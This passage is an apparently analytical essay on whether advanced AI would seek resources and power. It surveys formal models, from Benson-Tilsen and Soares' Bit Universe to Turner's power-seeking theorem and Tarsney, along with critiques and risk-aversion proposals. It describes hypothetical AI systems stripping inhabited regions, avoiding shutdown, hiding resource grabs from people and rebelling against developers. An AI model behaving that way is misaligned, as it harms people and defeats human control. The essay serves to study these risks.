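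The paperclip example can't show that most goals call for unlimited matter, because a goal of making as many physical objects as possible obviously requires it. Minsky's machine is better evidence for convergence because it would seek resources even though its goal has nothing to do with matter.

Yudkowsky's best-known line concerns the last step of the argument. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, he wrote that the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". Human bodies contain a tiny fraction of the Earth's atoms, so the line is better read as a description of indifference than as a prediction of what a machine would collect first. In the same passage, he pointed out that a galaxy full of happy beings needs matter and energy just as paperclips do. We can therefore tell little about whether a machine's goal is good or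 bad from its appetite for resources. In fiction, for example, CelestAI consumed the stars to make people happy.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expressed the argument mathematically. They divide an imaginary universe into regions, each with a state at every moment. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and its options in a region depend on the resources it sends there. An action may use up, preserve or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows a plan that leads to the highest possible total score.

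A resource in this model could be energy, a machine tool, or whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region. The agent can always leave a resource unused, so having more resources never makes it worse off.

The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score, whether the region holds a forest or a car park. It acts there only to achieve something elsewhere.

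A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may need resources to start with, but preserves them and produces something new. For example, building solar panels takes a lot of energy, which the panels later replace. A plan that needs no resources even at the start is a "free lunch".

If a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and it needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then taking it does the agent no harm. Some best plan therefore includes it. This result, Theorem 1, shows only that the agent might take the resources. The next theorem gives conditions under which it must.

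Let u be the best score the agent can get in all the other regions without taking anything from this one. Let v be a score it could get there with the help of the cheap lunch, and let c be the score this region contributes whatever its state. A plan that leaves the region's resources alone scores at most u + c, while the plan that takes them scores v + c. So if v is greater than u, every best plan takes resources from the region, which is Theorem 2. The resources have to be of some use elsewhere, but any gain, however small, is enough.

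Theorem 3 extends this to an agent whose score also depends on the state of the region. Let Δ be the difference between the agent's scores for the region's best and worst states. Taking the resources can lower the agent's score there by at most Δ, so if v − u is greater than Δ, every best plan still involves taking them. Suppose timber from a forest would raise a machine's score elsewhere from 100 to 130. If the state of the forest can change the machine's score by at most 10 points, the machine will fell trees. If it can change the score by 40 points, the theorem does not determine what the machine will do.

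Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the proofs aren't difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Their contribution was to state the conditions exactly, so that a critic can say which one fails.

### The Bit Universe

To show how such an agent behaves, the paper describes a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which releases one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, uses one unit. The agent values ones, possibly more in some regions than in others.

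A simple example has two regions of four bits each. Region a begins as 0000. People live in region h, which begins as 0110, and they want it to stay that way. The agent begins with no energy and gets one point for every 1 in region a, but region h doesn't affect its score.

If the agent leaves region h alone, it has to burn two bits of region a to get the energy to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four bits of region h, it gets enough energy to flip every bit in region a, and it scores 4. Burning counts as a free lunch here because it needs no energy to start. In the terms of Theorem 2, u is 2 and v is 4, so every best plan takes energy from region h.

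Now suppose the agent values ones in region h at two points each, twice as much as ones in region a. If it leaves region h alone, it scores 6, with four points for the two ones already there and two for region a. It can instead burn three bits of region a for three units of energy, use two units to turn region h into 1111, and use the third to flip the last bit of region a. That scores 8 + 1 = 9, the highest total available.

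The table compares the main plans. In the last column, w is the number of points the agent gives to each 1 in region h.

| Plan | Region h ends as | Region a ends as | Score if h counts for nothing | Score if ones in h count double | Score for any w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave h alone | 0110 | 11XX | 2 | 6 | 2 + 2w |
| Burn all of h | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Burn only the zeros in h | X11X | 111X | 3 | 7 | 3 + 2w |
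| Set all of h to one | 1111 | 1XXX | 1 | 9 | 1 + 4w |

The inhabitants of region h want it to stay 0110, but leaving it alone is never the agent's best plan. Burning the two zeros scores one point more, whatever the value of w, the number of points the agent gets for each 1. If w is below half a point, the agent burns the whole region. If w is between half a point and one point, it keeps the ones and burns the zeros. If w is above one point, it turns everything into ones.

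Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same lesson from the general case. An agent strips a region of resources if it is indifferent to the region, but if it likes something about the region, it remakes the region to have more of that thing. When the agent sets region h to 1111, it takes no energy from there. The inhabitants suffer because the agent cares about their region in the wrong way, not because it wants their resources.

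The inhabitants would be safe if the agent's goal included what they want and gave it enough weight. Suppose the agent still gets one point for each 1 in region a, plus three points if region h ends as exactly 0110. Leaving region h alone now scores 5, while burning it scores 4. But if each 1 in region a were worth ten points, burning region h would score 40 and leaving it alone only 23. A designer would also have to describe the desired state correctly. According to the paper, this is likely to be hard when the inhabitants are real people, whose preferences are far more complicated than four bits.

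### What the model assumes

The theorems hold for any universe that fits the definitions, but whether the real one does is another matter. The conclusion that a machine would strip or remake an inhabited region depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is a maximiser that finds the best of all feasible plans. The authors admit that no practical program could do this, and that their model can't say when an agent with limited abilities would start to gather resources. They are nevertheless confident that a powerful system that only approximated a maximiser would do the same if it could work out how.
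- The agent's total score is a sum over separate regions, and in practice it never levels off. In the Bit Universe, each further 1 in a region adds as many points as the one before. If the agent wanted a single 1 in region a and nothing more, it could get its full score without region h, and Theorem 2 would not apply. The authors also concede that real regions have no sharp boundaries.
- Nobody puts up costly resistance. If the people in region h could make the agent spend one unit of energy for every bit it burned there, burning would bring it nothing. The authors accept that an agent will trade when trade brings in more than force, and they think this a reasonable expectation as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than all of humanity together.
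- The agent knows the physics of its universe, so it can foresee the result of every action. It also stands outside that universe, and nothing that happens in a region can damage it unless someone adds a special rule. The authors call this separation unsatisfactory.

A weaker system might also resist without fighting. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro suggested that it might scramble its store of energy, such as starlight, in a way that only it could reverse. If a stronger system attacked, the weaker one could destroy the key and leave the attacker with nothing of use. The stronger system would then do better to trade, because in the model's terms an attack would no longer bring a net gain in resources.

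The theorem also can't show that taking resources from people would be worth the effort in our world. The paper argues that it probably would be, even for a machine that could find much more energy elsewhere in space, because the Earth's surface is rich in energy and people already extract a surplus from it. That is a factual judgement about our world, and the mathematics would still be sound if it were wrong.

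Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that the model shows Omohundro and Bostrom were right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality", and that powerful AI systems are not necessarily dangerous. On their account, developers can avoid building machines that maximise a score, or choose a score that takes proper account of the places where people live. Omohundro welcomed the paper as a great start on the science he had been asking for.

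## Whether useful resources would actually be sought

Philosophers who doubt that machines would pursue resources mostly accept that resources are useful. They deny that this is enough to make resources worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him with his goals, yet he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take and he might well fail.

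He also imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding energy would delay the delivery, so an agent with this goal has good reason to do neither.

Some people reply that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about the machine's goals. That is true of downsides such as having to do work it dislikes. But a failed attempt can also ruin an agent's chances of reaching its goal, whatever that goal is, and a more skilful agent fails less often.

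Suppose a machine has a 95 per cent chance of achieving its goal with the hardware it has, and would have a 99 per cent chance with more. If it tries to get more, people may notice and switch it off, in which case it fails. When the risk of this is 6 per cent, trying cuts its overall chance to 0.94 × 0.99, or about 93 per cent, so it should leave the hardware alone. When the risk is 1 per cent, trying raises its chance to about 98 per cent. The break-even risk is about 4 per cent. A machine could therefore ignore a useful resource for years and start to pursue it once it became good enough at getting it, without any change in its goal.

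Agents can also have several goals at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad, who also doubts that self-improvement will run away, separates three claims of increasing strength:

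- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

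Most people pursue money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. Evidence that resources are useful establishes only Goal Realization. An argument that machines would threaten humanity in their search for resources has to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### More useful than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a related gap in the idea that gathering resources "promotes" almost any goal. On a common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but philosophers have had trouble saying what the action should be compared with. If the comparison is with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, because it would be compared with itself. Yet a job applicant who is certain to get an offer unless she sends another message promotes her goal of getting the job by doing nothing.

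Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative, so an agent has a reason to do it only relative to that alternative. For example, almost whatever a man wants, he has more reason to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison, but this should worry his neighbours only if he is likely to face that choice.

Whether a machine has reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources therefore depends on the alternative. Almost any goal plausibly gives it reason to prefer extreme amounts to none, but it would rarely have only those two choices. A reason to prefer extreme amounts to moderate ones would be alarming, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to manage it with one dollar as with a million.

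A machine with an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, could always use more hardware. Sharadin argues that even such a machine may do better to pursue a moderate amount, because pursuing an extreme amount is harder and can fail in more damaging ways. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would try to seize everything at once, but it has less force against gradual growth. Someone who would never set out to become a billionaire may still accept every pay rise. Similarly, a machine with an open-ended goal could reach an extreme total through many moderate gains, each worth pursuing.

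### Goals drawn at random

Gallow tests the thesis by supposing that we know nothing about a machine's final goal. He reasons that, if the orthogonality thesis is right, people who build a superintelligence without designing its goal should treat the goal as a random draw. He then asks whether the machine would still be more likely to make some choices than others.

In his model, a "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, including what the machine itself does. The machine's goal gives every world a score. Gallow draws the scores at random under three conditions:

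- The expected score is the same for every world.
- A score is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as the same amount below it.
- The scores are independent, so learning how much the machine likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes any other.

Gallow proves that a machine that maximises expected utility is exactly as likely to prefer the first of any two plans as the second, even if one is to seize a power station and the other is to dance the Macarena. With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the machine's first choice, and he finds three biases.

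A machine is more likely to choose plans whose results are more certain. It values a plan by averaging the scores of the worlds that might result. An average of many random scores tends to lie near the middle, while a single score can be very high or very low. A plan whose result is certain is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow proves this for scores that follow the same bell curve. In his example, the machine chooses among three plans with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

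In many simple decisions, the machine is also more likely to keep its present goal than to change it. For example, it might later choose between two prizes, a and b. It will get whichever prize it now likes better if it keeps its goal, and a if it changes its goal. The three possible outcomes are a with the old goal, b with the old goal, and a with the new goal. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the machine keeps its goal two times out of three.

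The last bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose a machine can take a prize on any of ten days, and taking it ends the game. Only one of the ten plans takes the first day's prize, so if each plan is equally likely to be the best, the machine waits past the first day nine times out of ten.

Gallow argues that this bias towards further choices need not lead a machine to seek resources, even though money and energy usually give an agent more choices. In his example, a machine can stop safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying, and if it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan stops at the start and many plans play on, so a machine with a random goal is more likely to play than to stop. A machine can therefore be drawn to further choices without being drawn to survival or, for the same reason, to resources.

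Gallow finds no bias towards resources, survival, better technology or greater intelligence. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

### Plans and first steps

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft he posted online for comment, drew two strong objections. One commenter replied that the theorem about pairs of plans doesn't address the thesis, which concerns early steps, such as improving technology, that many different plans can share. Another objected to the assumption that scores are independent. A machine that would love a world with a million paperclips would presumably also like one with a million and one, but under this assumption its score for the first world is no guide to its score for the second.

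A simplified version of the first commenter's example shows how much both points matter. A machine has three steps in which to move a dial that starts at zero. Each move shifts the dial up or down by 0.01. At the first step only, the machine can improve its tools instead, and then each later move shifts the dial by 0.1. There are twelve plans, because the machine has three options at the first step and two at each of the later steps.

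If the plans' scores are independent, each plan is equally likely to be the best. Four of the twelve start by improving the machine's tools, so it does so one time in three, as often as if it chose its first step at random.

Now suppose that the machine gives similar scores to similar positions of the dial. In the simplest case, the score either always rises or always falls as the dial is turned up, with equal probability. The machine can move the dial by 0.2 with better tools but by only 0.03 without them, so it now improves its tools every time, whichever direction raises the score.

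Gallow's theorem about pairs still holds. A machine that wants the dial high prefers "improve, up, up" to "up, up, up", and one that wants it low has the opposite preference, so neither plan is more popular than the other. Yet all of these machines take the same first step, which shows that an even split between plans is compatible with complete agreement on how to begin.

Gallow told the commenter that two of his biases would work against each other in the original example, which had a million steps. More plans pass through an early gain in power, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter answered that one could set up the example so that neither bias applied, as in the version with the dial.

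The objections show that Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources depends heavily on the scores being independent, but not that realistic goals favour resources in general. For example, a machine that wants the dial at exactly 0.01 can get there with its original tools (up, up, down), while the better tools would move the dial too far. Whether machines would agree on the first step depends on what their goals are like, a question that drawing at random from all conceivable goals was supposed to avoid.

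### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to the thesis in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). In their model, as Thorstad describes it, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Later rewards count for less. A reward one step ahead counts γ (gamma) times as much as the same reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

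They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Power is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

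In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms and a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has two states beyond its entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one and must leave the other at the next step.

The table shows what happens if every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1 and the agent is extremely patient.

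| Choice | Power | Share of random goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 24 per cent |
| Left-hand room | 0.58 | 29 per cent |
| Right-hand room | 0.67 | 47 per cent |

The room with the most options has the most power and is the most common choice. Shutdown is the least common choice, but it is still best for nearly a quarter of the goals.

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on one way of drawing rewards at random, so they compared each goal with versions of itself that attach the same rewards to different states. If an agent gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each of the further states on the left and 1 for each on the right, it shuts itself down. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state on the left or right makes the agent go to that side instead.

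"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" considers every way of reassigning a given set of rewards among an agent's possible states. It proves that, whatever the rewards and however much the agent discounts future ones, at least as many reassignments favour the choice with more options as favour the choice with fewer. The theorem applies when the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, with its states relabelled, and the agent can't reach either set by another route. Because shutdown leaves an agent with only one state, most reassignments favour avoiding it.

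The theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues then conjectured that the best plans for a patient agent tend to involve "accumulating resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad observes that they gave no extended argument for this. An agent could keep many options open without taking anything from others, and power in their sense is also useful to a machine with a benign goal, such as saving the whales. The conjecture may be true in some environments, but the example with two rooms and a shutdown state includes no resources or other agents.

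### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the argument by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in a single step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in the two rooms, so most rearrangements of the rewards now make entering it the better choice. With ten states in Dreamland, and random rewards as in the table, entering would be the best choice for about 76 per cent of goals.

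A believer in the original argument could accept this result, which would mean that people could make a dangerous machine harmless by offering it a Dreamland. The believer could instead say that an intelligent agent would notice how alike the states in Dreamland are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it abandons the theorem's method, which counts states whether or not the agent cares about the differences between them. If ten ways of counting sheep are one option, then treating the states in the two rooms as separate options needs a justification.

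A defender can give such a justification for many goals. A machine that wants paperclips is indifferent between ways of counting sheep but cares whether it has one factory or two. This reasonable answer again relies on knowing something about the goal. Dreamland therefore shows that counting states can't settle what machines would do, not that they would welcome shutdown.

### Goals that come from training

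Thorstad's more general objection is that how an agent would behave with rearranged goals is little evidence of how it will behave with the goals it actually has. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. But his upbringing and moral learning made the swapped values very unlikely, so he didn't avoid them just by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements in which he would commit a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

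The same goes for a machine that learns from people. Thorstad expects a superintelligence with well-chosen, though imperfect, training data to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. He accepts that training can go wrong. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. But he thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations.

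His evidence for this is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do after long training to get results.

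His criticism of rearranged goals doesn't depend on that optimism. Training doesn't pick goals with equal probability, so the number of bad goals a machine might have had is a poor measure of the chance that it has one. The same objection applies to arguments that use random goals to reassure, including Gallow's. Companies train agents to finish long and difficult tasks, and if extra computing power or money usually helps with such tasks, training could favour goals and habits that lead agents to seek resources much more often than a random draw would. A commenter on Gallow's draft similarly wrote that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to use the probabilities that real training produces, but thought it far from obvious that the resulting goals would be dangerous.

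### Resources that help in every direction

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend the part of the thesis that is right. He also supposes that nobody knows the machine's goal, but he assumes less about it than Gallow. He assumes that rearranging a set of scores among the outcomes doesn't change how likely it is, that no way of scoring the outcomes is ruled out, and that the machine isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He doesn't assume that the scores are independent, so the objection about paperclips doesn't apply to his argument.

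Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If there are three possible outcomes, a machine with a small budget might be able to raise the probability of any one to 50 per cent, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. With a large budget, it might be able to raise any one to 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. The large budget widens the range of achievable probabilities for every outcome. If the machine scores the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the large budget raises its expected score from 0.625 to 0.85.

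Tarsney proves that a machine always chooses the wider range in a case like this, as long as it prefers some outcomes to others. It may even take a risk to get the wider range. In the example, it would accept up to a 26 per cent risk of its worst outcome in return for the chance of a large budget. If the extra options lie in only some directions, a machine with a random goal is still more likely than not to choose them, but they are useless for some goals.

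Tarsney's result seems to contradict Gallow's finding of no bias towards resources. The two differ mainly in what they count as an outcome. Gallow treats a world in which the machine took the money as always different from one in which it didn't, and the machine may care about that difference for its own sake. Tarsney's theorem requires the large budget to give access to the same outcomes as the small one, so it applies only if the machine doesn't care how it got the money. A machine that strongly disliked theft might leave stolen money alone, however useful it was.

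Tarsney acknowledges that machines could have such aversions, and that no resource would then be certain to attract them. He adds that, if we know nothing about a machine, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Machines might therefore still seek power more often than not. This reasoning holds only if nobody knows anything about the machine, but its designers usually know something about it.

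Tarsney also calls the link between his theorem and real resources idealised. Money, energy and computing power help with many goals, but saying that they help with every goal in every direction is a large step. Nearly all real choices involve trade-offs. A machine that spends a year building a power station can't spend the same year doing something else, so neither choice includes everything the other offers.

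When there is a trade-off between two abilities, it can be impossible to say which gives a machine more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and a machine can have one of two abilities. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 50 per cent and leave the others at about 17 per cent each. A machine that scores three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 will rule out the fourth, which guarantees it a score of 1. Raising one of the other three would give it an expected score of only 0.83. A machine that scores a single outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 will instead raise that outcome, because this gives it an expected score of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for ruling out one of the others.

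Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what such machines would choose. A prediction must take into account whether a machine's goals are easy or hard to satisfy. In choices of this kind, the claim that machines seek power predicts nothing without more information about their goals.

The prediction is more reliable when a machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required great sacrifices. Machines in a world like the present human one, with many rivals and no realistic hope of absolute power, would be much harder to predict. Pursuing power there is very risky and rules out some things an agent may want, such as a quiet private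 life.

More power for a machine doesn't always mean less for anyone else. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Gaining power comes at least partly at others' expense when the people or machines involved want different things and refuse to give way.

### The version that survives

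The claim that resources such as energy and money would help with a wide range of goals is secure, and none of these critics denies it. There are exceptions, such as Sharadin's example of a person who wants to remain middle class and would fail by becoming rich.

The claim that a wide range of machines would pursue resources holds only under certain conditions. An agent will seek more of a resource if it still has a use for it, if the resource is worth more to it than what it gives up in the attempt, and if its goal contains nothing that counts heavily against taking it. Omohundro's chess robot meets these conditions when the bank is easy to rob, and the machine delivering milk does not. Greater ability and a lack of serious rivals both make the second condition easier to meet. The claim does not hold up when it is made without information about goals or circumstances. Gallow's and Tarsney's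 opposite results depend on what they assume about outcomes, and the conclusion of the theorem about rooms reverses once shutdown becomes Dreamland.

This work neither establishes nor rules out Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Gallow and Thorstad mostly show that particular arguments fail, which doesn't show that machines would be safe. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim the chance is that high, and his theorems can't determine it, because the chance depends on the goals training produces and the risks the machine would face.

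Thorstad asks how badly a machine's goal would have to go wrong before the machine would disempower humanity to pursue it. A slight error, such as placing a little too much value on people drinking green tea, would not be enough. A large enough error might give human disempowerment far too little weight, or give something else so much value that a feasible amount of it outweighed the harm. Suppose a machine loses a million points if it disempowers humanity and gains one point for every paperclip. The penalty protects people as long as taking over would yield fewer than a million extra paperclips, but the metal of a whole planet would yield far more. A larger penalty raises the threshold, but no fixed penalty is safe if the machine can keep gaining points without limit.

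## Goals that stop at enough

A machine that gains a point for every paperclip can always raise its score by making another. A satiable goal is one that limited resources can meet fully or almost fully, so a machine with such a goal soon gains little or nothing from more resources. How much a machine would risk to get more depends on how its score rises with its resources.

### A score that levels off

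Two hypothetical agents start with nothing. With r units of a resource, the first scores r and the second scores r/(r + 1). The second therefore scores 0.5 with one unit, 0.9 with nine and 0.99 with ninety-nine, and never reaches 1.

Suppose each agent can take one unit for certain or gamble on a billion units and get nothing if it loses. The first agent values a billion units a billion times as much as one unit, so it gambles whenever its chance of winning is above one in a billion. The second agent values one unit at 0.5 and a billion units at just under 1, so it gambles only if its chance of winning is above about one half.

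The second agent would still take a billion units if it could do so without giving anything up or taking any risk. When each added unit raises its score by less, an agent will sacrifice less for additional resources, but it still has a reason to take them until the score stops rising altogether.

### A cap in the toy universe

In the two-region universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent burned the people's region because this raised its score from 2 to 4. If its score is capped at 2, the agent no longer has to burn that region to reach the maximum.

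But the cap alone doesn't protect the people. Burning their region also scores 2, so the agent is indifferent between the two plans. Deducting a hundredth of a point for every bit it changes there would be enough to make it leave the region alone. Without the cap, the deduction would have to be more than half a point per bit.

Whether a goal can be satisfied in practice also depends on how high the cap is and what the agent already has. An agent whose score kept rising up to three ones could not reach that cap with its own four bits, and would burn two of the people's bits to do it.

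### Being sure of a thousand paperclips

The standard objection is that even a limited goal can lead a machine to gather resources endlessly. Minsky's machine, for example, would take over a planet to become surer of a single proof. A machine whose goal is to have 1,000 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has them, because it might have miscounted or someone might steal one.

If the machine scores 1 for having the paperclips and 0 otherwise, its expected score equals its confidence that it has them. At 99.9 per cent confidence, it can gain at most 0.1 percentage points. Suppose it could seize a data centre to check its count, but the attempt had a 0.2 per cent chance of ruining the task, perhaps because people would notice and confiscate the paperclips. Even if the checking were perfect, the attempt would lower the machine's expected score to 99.8 per cent. If seizing the data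 centre had no downside, though, it would still be worth doing for any gain in confidence, however small.

The objection is therefore correct that the appetite for resources never quite disappears, but that appetite becomes very weak. A machine with no limit on its score would accept almost a 50 per cent risk of losing everything if it expected the data centre to double its output of paperclips. The machine whose goal is only 1,000 paperclips would accept a risk of at most 0.1 per cent, falling to 0.01 per cent once it is 99.99 per cent confident of meeting that goal. Deducting 0.002 points for using any outside hardware would stop it from taking the data centre even if doing so carried no risk.

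### Satisficing

Another approach is to change how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the suggestion to a 1956 paper by the economist Herbert Simon. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer that aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten, it stops building and checking, whereas a maximiser with a capped score might keep recounting the ones it has.

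This rule allows any plan that reaches the target, however destructive. Building a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible would easily bring the expected total above nine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call building a powerful sub-agent "a surefire way to satisfice". The satisficer might then do nothing more while the sub-agent consumed everything in reach. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code might also turn itself into a maximiser, which would be more certain to keep meeting the target.

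The risk that a satisficer will hand its job to another mind depends on the order in which it considers its options. If it tries simple plans first, it will probably find an ordinary way to make ten paperclips long before it considers designing another mind. But for software that can start other programs with one command, handing over the job may be the simplest plan.

A quantiliser avoids some of this trouble by choosing at random among, say, the best 10 per cent of the plans that an ordinary worker might try. If an ordinary worker would build a runaway maximiser one time in a million, the quantiliser would do so at most one time in 100,000. Training such a system is an open problem, as one of Forethought's writers told a reader.

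### Impatience and deadlines

An agent with a time preference gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom argued that this wouldn't stop a machine from expanding, because a machine that gives little weight to the benefit of launching a probe in a thousand years also gives little weight to the resources the launch would use. His argument works when the machine uses the resources and gets the benefit at about the same time, but not when it uses them now and benefits much later. Take a project that uses one unit today and returns a million units in 200 years. To an agent that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the return is worth about 58 units today. At 10 per cent a year it is worth about 0.005 units, so the agent doesn't start the project.

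Discounting can also make an endless task almost satiable. If a machine earns points for every day a lamp stays lit, and the value of a day halves every three years, it can earn half of its possible total in the first three years and about 90 per cent in the first ten. It therefore has little reason to settle other stars to protect the lamp.

But an impatient machine may be more likely to steal, because a stolen data centre is useful at once, while a new one takes years to build.

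Deadlines have a similar effect. If a machine has to translate a book by Friday and nothing after that affects its score, it has no use for a power station that will open next year. It could still use rented or stolen computers. The task also needs a limit on quantity, because a machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible by Friday would have reason to acquire as much hardware as it could before then. Unless its score covers what happens after the deadline, it has no reason to switch off any helpers it has started.

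### Machines that avoid risk

Some researchers want to train AI systems to have scores that level off. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends making AI systems value each extra dollar less than the one before, whatever their final goals turn out to be. The proposed score for a wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α (alpha) sets how quickly the score levels off. In the main example α is 0.01, so $100 scores 0.63, $394 scores 0.98, and all the resources in the universe score 1.

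Goals that stop at enough are meant to make bargains possible even with a machine that has ended up with a goal its developers didn't intend. In the paper's example, the machine assigns a rebellion a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe and a 50 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. The developers offer to pay it for cooperating, and it estimates a 51 per cent chance that they will keep their word. Rebellion has an expected score of 0.5. The expected score for cooperation is 0.51 times the score the machine gets from the payment, which passes 0.5 when the payment is about $394. A wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much if the machine discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. A machine whose score rose in proportion to its wealth would need an offer of more than half the universe to cooperate, even if it were certain of being paid.

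The r/(r + 1) agent would be harder to bargain with because it takes more risks as it gets richer. If it can choose between one unit for certain and a 50% chance of four, it takes the certain unit when it has nothing and gambles when it already has 99. An agent using the proposed formula makes the same choice at every level of wealth.

The value of α doesn't have to be exact. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the payment needed would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a company might gladly pay for a superintelligence's work. If α were much too large, the machine would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

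Bargaining fails if the machine thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. No payment can score above 1, so offering more cannot make up for the difference. The proposal is therefore most useful with machines that are not yet powerful enough to be sure of winning.

The formula also creates a problem with losses, because it limits how much value gains can add but not how much losses can subtract. Forethought describes a machine that gains from blue paperclips and loses from red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A machine that cared only about human welfare in this way might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. The paper therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare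 without constraints.

Developers can safely train a machine only on small gambles, but they need it to be cautious about enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution carries over. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it imaginary prizes far larger than the world economy. Before training, it chose the safe option, "Cooperate", about 2 per cent of the time. The two best training methods raised this to around 70 per cent, and two others to 52 and 39 per cent. This is a large effect for such a jump in stakes, but a machine that still chose to rebel three times in ten would not be safe. The model also only answered written questions, which is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do with a real opportunity.

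An agent's circumstances can also change its attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) analyses agents that must stop when their resources run out, and finds that this can make them either more cautious or more reckless. For example, an agent might have five units and need ten by tonight to keep running. It does better to bet all five on an even chance of doubling them than to earn one more for certain. Keeping a machine short of resources could therefore make it take risks that its goal alone would not justify.

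### Bargains over cheap goals

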